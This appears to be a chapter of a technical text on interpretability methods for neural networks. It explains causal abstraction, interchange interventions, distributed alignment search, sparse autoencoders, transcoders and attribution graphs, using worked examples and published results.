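Language models can also preserve differences between inputs that do not change their predictions. Nikolaou and colleagues added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They report that the predicted next word is "dog" whichever passage comes first, yet no two of the final states in Llama 3.1 8B were closer than 6.2. An exact test for collisions would count all these states as different. To find out which differences matter, researchers have to measure how much each one changes the output.

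## Testing a proposed algorithm against the network

Researchers can decide which differences between activations matter by proposing an algorithm for the whole task. The algorithm implies that some differences should change the output in a particular way and that others should have no effect, and researchers can test both implications. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) developed much of the theory behind these tests in *Causal Abstraction*, where they ask when a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a network.

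### Swapping one value in the algorithm and the network

Causal abstraction treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and of rules that calculate each variable from others. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its rule with a fixed value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two agree under matching interventions:

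τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to an intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the network's activations to values of the algorithm's variables.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build on this condition to define what it means for a network, or a brain, to implement a computation. However, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version of the condition, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons and may leave some neurons unassigned.

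Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the theory with a task from psychology. A person or animal sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not managed it. The task is known as hierarchical equality, (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), and an obvious algorithm for it has two intermediate variables:

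left = (x1 = x2)

right = (x3 = x4)

answer = (left = right)

The following network, a simplified version of one they built by hand, does the task when every input is 0 or 1:

a1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and a2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

b1 = max(0, x3 − x4) and b2 = max(0, x4 − x3)

y = |a1 + a2 − b1 − b2|

The network's answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" otherwise. The hypothesis is that a1 and a2 together represent "left", which is true when they are equal, and that b1 and b2 represent "right" in the same way.

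To test where the network represents "left", we need two inputs, a base and a source. We run the network on the base but give a1 and a2 the values they have on the source:

| Run | a1, a2 | b1, b2 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,0,1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | no |
| Source (1,0,0,0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | no |
| Base with a1 and a2 from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

We then make the same swap in the algorithm. On the base, "left" is true and "right" is false. Taking "left" from the source makes both false, so the algorithm's answer also changes to "yes". Neither input gives this answer by itself, so the network cannot have passed the test just because the swap copied the source's answer.

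Such a swap is called an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as activation patching, except that an algorithm predicts the result in advance. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the prediction is right:

IIA = (swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer) / (all swaps tested)

The network has 16 possible inputs and therefore 256 pairs of base and source. IIA for this hypothesis is 100 per cent. If we had assumed that a1 alone represents "left", the network would match the prediction in 168 of the 256 swaps, or 66 per cent. Swapping something with no effect on the output would already score 50 per cent, because the base and the source have the same value of "left" in half the pairs, and the algorithm then predicts no change.

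The test can also reject an algorithm that gives the right answer for every input. With inputs of 0 and 1, we could compare x1 with x3 and x2 with x4, then check whether the two results agree. This always gives the same answer as the original algorithm. But the sources (0,0,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) both set all four hidden units to 0, so swapping in hidden activations from either source must have the same effect, whichever hidden units we choose. The algorithm predicts different effects because x1 equals x3 only in the first source, so at least one of its predictions is wrong.

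### Variables spread over many neurons

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Suppose a network represents two variables, u and v, with neurons n1 = u + v and n2 = u − v. The base has u = 0 and v = 1, so its neurons are (1, −1). The source has u = 1 and v = 0, so its neurons are (1, 1). Changing only u in the base should give u = 1 and v = 1, so the neurons should become (2, 0). But copying n1 from the source into the base changes nothing, and copying n2 changes v as well as u.

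Rotating the axes by 45 degrees solves this. One new coordinate is then proportional to n1 + n2, which equals 2u, and the other to n1 − n2, which equals 2v. If we swap only the coordinate for u and rotate back, we get (2, 0).

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a suitable rotation R from examples:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activation vectors h_base and h_source at one layer.
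2. Calculate R h_base and R h_source, and replace the first k coordinates of the former with those of the latter.
3. Multiply the result by R⁻¹ to return to the original axes, and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust R to make the algorithm's predicted answer more probable, without changing the network's weights.

Researchers repeat these steps for many pairs and then measure IIA on pairs they did not use for training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on hierarchical equality. They matched the algorithm to a hidden layer's activations after rotating them, but could not match it to groups of individual neurons.

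The rotation is an alignment map, a function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. The map must be invertible so that researchers can turn the swapped values back into activations.

### Replacing everything that should not matter

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing activations with others that should be equivalent under that hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that the later layers use an activation only to tell whether x1 equals x2. Researchers replace that activation with its value on a randomly chosen input that has the same answer to this question. They replace activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with values from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

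For the input (1,1,0,1), for example, we can take the values of the hidden units a1 and a2 from an input that starts with (0,0), and those of b1 and b2 from an input that ends with (1,0). Both a1 and a2 stay at 0, while b1 changes from 0 to 1 and b2 changes from 1 to 0. The output is still 1, as the hypothesis predicts.

It is false that a1 and a2 matter only because they show whether x1 is greater than x2. If that were true, we could replace their values for an input that starts with (1,1) with those for an input that starts with (0,1) without changing the output, since x1 is not greater than x2 in either. But this replacement sets a1 to 0 and a2 to 1, and the output changes from 1 to 0.

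Scrubbing replaces many activations at once, so it can reveal mistakes that a single swap would miss. However, a hypothesis can draw too many distinctions and still pass. If it treats no two inputs as interchangeable, it passes automatically because there are no replacements to make. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues include scrubbing, path patching, causal tracing and circuit analysis among the methods that causal abstraction can describe in common terms.

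### When any algorithm fits any network

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that almost any physical system can count as running almost any program if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring the system to respond to interventions as the program would. Causal abstraction includes this requirement, but the requirement is not enough to avoid the conclusion if the alignment map can be any invertible function.

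Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer is injective, so no two inputs have the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation vector that produces it.
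- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, with at least one left over in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The theorem concerns interventions whose values come from running the network or algorithm on other inputs, as in DAS. Injectivity is a realistic assumption for transformers, since in theory different prompts almost never produce the same activations.

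The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Since every input has its own activation vector, a map can in principle identify the input from the vector and calculate the value of the algorithm's variable for that input. The map puts this value in one coordinate and keeps the remaining information in the spare ones. A swap can then create a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The construction leaves open which activation vector this combination corresponds to, so the map can use one from which the remaining layers give the predicted answer.

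The altered XOR network, in which all four hidden states differ, is a small example of this. According to the false account, the network calculates s1 = x1(1 − x2) and s2 = x2(1 − x1) and adds them. Suppose a map puts s1 in one coordinate and a label for the input in the other. If we swap s1 = 1 into a run on (1,1), where s2 is 0, the false account predicts an output of 1. No input produces this combination of s1 and label, so we can assign it to any unused hidden state. If we choose (1.5, 0.25), the output is 1.5 − 2·0.25 = 1, as predicted.

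Swaps of s1 can create only three other new combinations, and we can choose a suitable hidden state for each. The false account then passes every test of s1 with an error of at most 0.01. The network never calculates s1, because the map does the whole calculation. This trick is impossible in the original XOR network because its hidden layer merges (0,1) and (1,0).

### Finding algorithms in random networks

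Sutter and colleagues also tested whether researchers could learn such maps in practice. For hierarchical equality, they used a three-layer network with 16 neurons per hidden layer, whose inputs x1 to x4 were each a vector of four numbers. They compared three kinds of alignment map. One assigned variables directly to neurons, another rotated the activations as in DAS, and the most flexible was an invertible neural network.

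On the trained network, the flexible maps gave close to perfect IIA at every layer for the algorithm with "left" and "right", while rotations gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones. The rotation results alone would normally suggest that the third layer no longer represents these variables in an accessible form.

They then applied flexible maps to the same network with random weights. IIA exceeded 80 per cent in the best of five runs. The network had learned nothing about the task, so the high score must have come largely from the map. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

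Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, the task of choosing between two names. Their proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map, IIA was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the map could still match them to the algorithm after training, though less accurately.

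The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the first step. With rotations, IIA followed the model's accuracy more closely but sometimes exceeded it, so even a rotation may have learned part of the task.

Random networks do not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover these experiments. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because constructing it requires perfect information about the network and its hidden states.

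The learned maps generalised to new examples of hierarchical equality, but the map for indirect object identification failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The flexible maps also failed to match an algorithm that begins by copying x1, for which IIA stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the hidden states contained x1 but that the flexible map was too small to use it.

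Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network represents in another way, but if they allow any map, a match is no evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm. Probes have the same problem, and measuring the effect of interventions does not remove it.

### False matches with linear maps

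Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also produce false matches. Their thought experiment starts with a language model that chooses singular or plural verbs correctly. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before, yet an alignment map can make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

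For example, let g be −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and let n be a unit that makes the verb plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. If we take the state for "the man" and replace its component along the diagonal between the g and n axes with the one from "the woman", the state moves from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), on the border between "is" and "are". A linear map that can stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them can move the state to (1, 1) instead, and the model then predicts "are".

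The swap reads one direction and writes to another, although the model never connects the two. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It resembles the subspace patching illusion, but the direction that changes the output need not be dormant. In this example, (1, 1) is the state that "the women" would normally produce, so checking whether the patched activation looks natural would not reveal the problem.

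They prove that an invertible linear map can make such a connection if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output strongly enough. The two directions can be unrelated. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

In practice, they used maps that rotate the activations and then apply a general linear transformation to only two dimensions. In Pythia 1B, such a map connected a subject's gender to the verb's number, and the effect carried over to new sentences. This false match is harmless because nobody would propose it as an explanation of the model. The second case is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible.

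The second case was two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits, and uses a "carry" variable to record whether the ones digits add up to more than 9. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, so swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Earlier researchers could not find this variable with rotations, but Sutter and colleagues found a map that passed the test in most cases at the layer where it worked best.

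They then moved activations within the map's two dimensions and recorded how the answer changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that raised or lowered the answer by 10. When they applied the method to subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects lined up with the direction that changed the verb's form.

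If the model used these two dimensions to carry, removing them should damage its arithmetic. But accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. Sutter and colleagues note that later components might have compensated for the loss. Still, the researchers could also connect the carry information to changes other than 10, which a carry variable should not allow. The experiment shows that a high score in a swap test is poor evidence that researchers have found a carry variable, though Llama may still have one.

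### Counting the explanations that pass

Even a plausible match between an algorithm and the network may be one of many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list possible explanations and test each one. They call a method "identifiable", a term from statistics, if its criteria leave only one explanation.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. To find circuits, they first removed every possible combination of components and kept the circuits that still gave all the right answers. They then tried to label each remaining neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A label had to be consistent with the neuron's activations and with the labels of the neurons that feed into it.

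The two-unit XOR network shows why one neuron can have several possible labels. The hidden unit h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so we could label it OR by putting a threshold between 0 and 1, or AND by putting it between 1 and 2. AND fails because neither hidden unit's label would then distinguish (0,0) from (0,1), which require different outputs. A network with more neurons has more ways to make the labels consistent.

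Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places where the network might implement it. They listed 56 formulas for XOR but tested only two by hand in this example. For each of the two, they looked for groups of neurons with perfect IIA, and counted only mappings that did not fit inside a larger one.

| What they counted | Number that passed |
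|---|---|
| Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations of all circuits together | 45,543 |
| Algorithms with perfect IIA, out of two tested | 2 |
| Locations for the two algorithms together | 159 |

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers of interpretations and mappings, but only up to about four gates.

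A larger network was trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Listing every explanation of it was not feasible, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Two such explanations can both be true if the network does the same calculation in both places. Similarly, two different circuits can each describe part of one mechanism.

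The finding that both algorithms passed is harder to dismiss, because they describe different intermediate steps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the same two causal models can have several valid alignment maps between them. A researcher who tests one algorithm and finds perfect IIA therefore doesn't know whether a different algorithm would have done equally well.

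### Which explanations to accept

The simplest response is to restrict alignment maps to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues (2025) recommend this if there is reason to believe that the network represents the relevant features linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard give some support for this belief, reporting that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model represented non-linearly and used causally. But small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can represent a symbol by the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the sequence by the vector's size.

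Researchers who use only linear maps may also find only linear variables because they never look for others. Requiring linear maps excludes the lookup tables that make the general theorem possible, but parasite features show that it does not rule out every false match.

The choice of translation matters even when the translation is short and exact. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that calculates "left" and then calculates the answer directly from all four inputs, without a separate step for "right". Since "right" is true exactly when "left" and the answer agree, one can translate this circuit into the original algorithm and back. But to change "left" while keeping "right" fixed, one has to set the value of "left" and also replace the rule for the answer with one that uses only x3 and x4. Geiger, Harding and Icard question whether such a circuit implements the algorithm with two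 comparisons.

They argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach such questions. An alignment map should work on inputs and interventions that researchers did not use to find it. Sutter and colleagues (2025) also see generalisation as a way to separate real understanding from memorised training data. Their own map for indirect object identification would fail this requirement, since it did not work with new names.

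This is a good reason to reject a map that amounts to a lookup table, but success on new examples of the same kind is not enough to accept a map. The parasite features also succeeded on such examples. The main evidence against them was that the model could still add after losing the supposed carry variable.

Another option is to penalise complicated explanations. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity with probes and never agreed on how to settle it. Some used control tasks, and others measured how much information it took to describe the probe. Researchers have already adapted control tasks to alignment maps, but they have no accepted rule for how much extra accuracy should justify a more complex map.

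Simplicity can also conflict with accuracy when an algorithm fits almost perfectly, so the algorithm with the highest IIA isn't always the best explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that does hierarchical equality correctly except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. An algorithm with this exception built in would match the network perfectly. The simpler algorithm, without the exception, may be more useful because it lets us say that the network has misrepresented the pair, which explains why its answer is wrong.

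Gauderis and colleagues offered a more systematic answer in May 2026, which they call compositional interpretability. They measure the length of an explanation together with the information it loses:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour

They set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it, rather than minimising the total. The length includes the method for translating the network's parts into human terms. A lookup table for the XOR network would be short, but one covering every prompt a language model could receive would be impossibly long.

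They also require the explanation to work part by part. For each part f that it explains, one must be able to reconstruct what f does from its description, to within a chosen error ε:

d(f, reconstruction of f) ≤ ε

The function d measures the difference between the two. In the XOR network, "h1 counts the ones" is precise enough to reconstruct h1. The false account with s1 and s2 cannot reconstruct it, because s1 and s2 are both 0 for (0,0) and (1,1), while h1 is 0 for (0,0) and 2 for (1,1). If every part passes, combining the reconstructions also recovers the behaviour of the whole.

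Gauderis and colleagues say that causal abstraction requires researchers to know in advance which algorithm and which kinds of map to test. Their approach instead rewrites the network as simpler parts that together compute the same function. Researchers can then use these parts to propose algorithms to test with DAS. Rewriting improves the explanation only if it simplifies the description of the parts more than it complicates their interpretation.

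This would rule out many arbitrary matches, but how difficult a part is to interpret depends on the person and is hard to measure. Gauderis and colleagues hope that shorter descriptions will usually be easier to understand, because the regularities a network exploits are often ones that people use too. They call this a conjecture, and their formal results do not depend on it. They leave describing the parts and validating those descriptions to future research. For now, compositional interpretability does more to define a better explanation than to provide a way to find one in a large language model.

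Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may serve equally well if the purpose is to predict or control a network. Their example is classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but lead to the same experimental predictions. For researchers who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter causal criteria that account for every part of the network, or a combination of several kinds of test. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and a circuit with one more neuron is not obviously wrong.

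The two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, whereas two algorithms with perfect IIA have only been shown to agree with the network on the swaps that researchers tested. The algorithms may make different predictions when someone sets an activation to a value that no input produces. A researcher who wants to control the network in this way has to test those predictions before treating the two algorithms as equally good.

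## Replacement models and what they leave unexplained

Researchers can test whether a network implements an algorithm only after someone has proposed that algorithm, and nobody has done so for most of what language models do. Another approach is to train a second, more interpretable model to replace parts of the first, so that researchers don't have to say in advance which features or steps they expect. They then need to find out how much the replacement misses and whether it gets its results in the same way as the original.

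### Sparse autoencoders

Because of superposition, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them again. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, almost all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard encoder and decoder:

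z = max(0, W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each entry of z measures how strongly one feature is present, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in activation space. The two b terms are constants. Training minimises:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature costly, so that the SAE learns to describe each activation with few of them. Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild is the error term e:

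x = x̂ + e

This decomposition is exact for every SAE, even a bad one, because e is defined as x − x̂. For example, if an SAE always returned zero, e would equal x.

In the earlier example, three features are stored in two numbers, with directions 120 degrees apart. An SAE could use these directions for both its encoder and its decoder, with no constants. As before, the encoder would read single features correctly, but if the first two are active and x is (1/2, √3/2), the encoder would give only (1/2, 1/2, 0). The decoder would turn this into (1/4, √3/4), which is half of x, leaving the other half as the error term.

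The sparsity penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how active features are. If a single feature is active with strength 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE returns 0.9 instead of 1. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a TopK SAE, which has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. They trained their largest one, with 16 million features, on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens.

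An SAE can be sparse and accurate without being informative if it is just another lookup table. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly with a separate feature for every possible activation. The labels that people or language models give features can also be too broad. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the label "stop" still got a high score on an automated test, because the score depended mostly on whether a label covered the right examples and hardly dropped when it also covered wrong ones.

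### Two scores and what they hide

One common score for an SAE is the fraction of variance explained, with the average activation as the baseline. Large activations dominate this score, whether or not the network uses them. Suppose an activation consists of the two numbers 10u and v, where u and v are each 1 or −1 at random, and the output depends only on v. An SAE that reconstructs the first number and omits the second explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99 per cent, but a network given this reconstruction would produce the right output only by chance.

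Researchers therefore also put x̂ in place of x, run the rest of the model and measure its loss at predicting the next token. A common way to report the result is the fraction of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_zero is the loss with the activations set to zero. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature SAE recovered 98.2 per cent by this measure. Yet they report that GPT-4 with this SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power.

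Both figures can be true because setting the whole residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose, for example, that L_model is 2 and L_zero is 12. Recovering 98.2 per cent of the difference gives a loss of 12 − 9.82 = 2.18. Suppose also that training with ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 8 per cent, which is the drop from 2.18 to 2. The missing 1.8 per cent then corresponds to losing nine tenths of the training compute. If L_zero were 22, the same SAE would score 99.1 per cent with the same loss of 2.18.

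The comparison with compute is easier to interpret, but it doesn't mean that the model lost 90 per cent of its abilities. It also measures only the damage from replacing the activations at one layer.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) notes that training an SAE directly to preserve the model's predictions tends to make its reconstructions worse, because different activations can lead to the same output. In the XOR network, the hidden states (0,0) and (2,1) both give an output of 0. An SAE trained only on the output could return (0,0) for the input (1,1), whose hidden state is actually (2,1). This would have perfect behavioural faithfulness but misrepresent the hidden layer. The paper proposes ordinary training until the last 25 million tokens, then training that rewards both accurate reconstructions and accurate predictions. This improved results slightly more than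 rewarding both throughout.

### Transcoders imitate what a layer computes

An SAE describes the contents of a layer but not how the model calculated them. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, again using a small number of active features. Researchers can replace the layer with the transcoder and trace how earlier features contribute to later ones, without analysing the layer's own neurons.

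A transcoder can match a layer perfectly and still calculate its output differently. We could replace the hidden layer of the XOR network with these two features:

f1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

f2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = f1 + f2

The transcoder's outputs are right for all four inputs. It is also sparser than the original, with an average of 0.5 active features per input compared with 1 active hidden unit, so training would favour it. But on these inputs, f1 and f2 equal x1(1 − x2) and x2(1 − x1), the intermediate values of the false account of this network. For (0.5, 0.5), which is not one of the four inputs, the network outputs 1 and the transcoder outputs 0.

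In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about their own transcoders. Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on the training data might have learned a fundamentally different function. They hope that varied training data and the requirement to match every layer's output reduce this risk, but they do not claim to have removed it.

### The cross-layer transcoder

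The replacement model in *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

Here, x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ contains the activations of the features that read it, and ŷ^ℓ is the reconstruction of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared reconstruction errors of all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

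Models often strengthen the same information at several layers in a row. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer. This made the explanation much shorter, but it no longer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter explanation is unfaithful to it.

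They trained these transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active at each token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token, and an error of about 21.7 per cent.

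When the 10-million-feature transcoder replaced all the MLP layers of the small model, the most likely next token matched the original's in about 50 per cent of cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. The replacement also kept the original's attention layers, so the transcoder had to reproduce only part of the model.

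### From a prompt to a graph

A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time cannot explain every answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model, and use it to draw an attribution graph:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the divisors in its rescaling steps. They then keep these fixed.
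2. At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect later nodes but have no explanation themselves.
3. They calculate how much each active feature, input token and error node directly contributes to every later feature and to the output. If a_s is the activation of source s and w_{s→t} is the weight from s to target t, the contribution is a_s · w_{s→t}.
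4. They remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones together by hand.

The third step is possible because the attention patterns and divisors are fixed, which makes the input to each feature, before its threshold, exactly the sum of its incoming contributions. If the patterns and divisors could vary, the effect of one feature on another would depend on everything else in the prompt.

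Pruning makes the graph easier to read but less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, the default graph with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 nodes had 0.58. The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from errors or removed nodes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model name a capital. These two paths combine to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both two-step reasoning and a more direct association.

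### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

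They then took features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model produced "Sacramento". Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but some needed larger changes to the activations.

This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state. The swap produced a specific new answer, and nobody had trained the features to make swaps work, as they had with the alignment maps that produced parasite features. The researchers also chose the labels and groups before they measured the effects. But the test leaves a lot of detail unchecked, because they changed whole groups of features and often had to set them to a negative multiple of their normal values instead of turning them off.

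Some of the effects in these experiments were also guaranteed in advance. The method holds MLP outputs at chosen values up to a given layer, so changes to features before that layer must match the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's answers the most important evidence.

In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found one path that calculates the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but not what it would change to.

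They also compared the graphs with ablations more systematically, ablating every feature on 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

### Prompts that the graphs cannot explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published, including the Dallas example, are successes, so they show what the method can reveal but not how often it does so. Even in these cases, they write, their discoveries cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

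Many failures come from the fixed attention patterns. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". It does not show why the model attended to that token, although matching the two occurrences of "Aunt" is the main step in an induction head. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because "B" labels the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

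In other cases, too much of the graph consists of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware, written with garbled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include this suppression. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

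Other researchers can look for such failures, at least in models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for several of them.

### How errors build up across layers

A replacement model can be accurate at each layer and still fail as a whole. Suppose each of the small model's 17 replaced MLP layers independently has probability p of leaving the final prediction unchanged, and later layers cannot correct errors. The prediction then stays the same with probability p¹⁷, so a match rate of 50 per cent would require p to be about 0.96. With the same p, a model with 60 such layers would keep only 9 per cent of its predictions.

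The independence assumption is crude, because errors can cancel out or make each other worse. A slightly more realistic calculation tracks the size of the error. Suppose that each layer adds a new error equal to 5 per cent of the activation's length, and multiplies the existing error by a factor g. In the worst case, all the errors point in the same direction, and the total after L layers is:

error = 0.05 × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(L−1))

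| Factor g | After 5 layers | After 17 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (errors shrink) | 20% | 42% |
| 1 (errors persist) | 25% | 85% |
| 1.1 (errors grow) | 31% | 203% |

If the errors instead point in unrelated directions and g is 1, the length of their sum grows with the square root of the number of layers and reaches only about 21 per cent after 17 layers. We can therefore infer little about the whole model from a reconstruction score for single layers unless we also know how later layers respond to the errors.

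Error nodes prevent this build-up in the local replacement model, but only while the input and activations stay the same. Suppose we explain the XOR network by h1 alone. On the input (1,1), h1 is 2 and the output is 0, so an error term of −2 makes the explanation exact. If we now change x1 to 0, h1 falls to 1 and the explanation predicts 1 − 2 = −1. The real output is 1. The prediction is wrong because h2 has also changed, while the error term has kept its old value.

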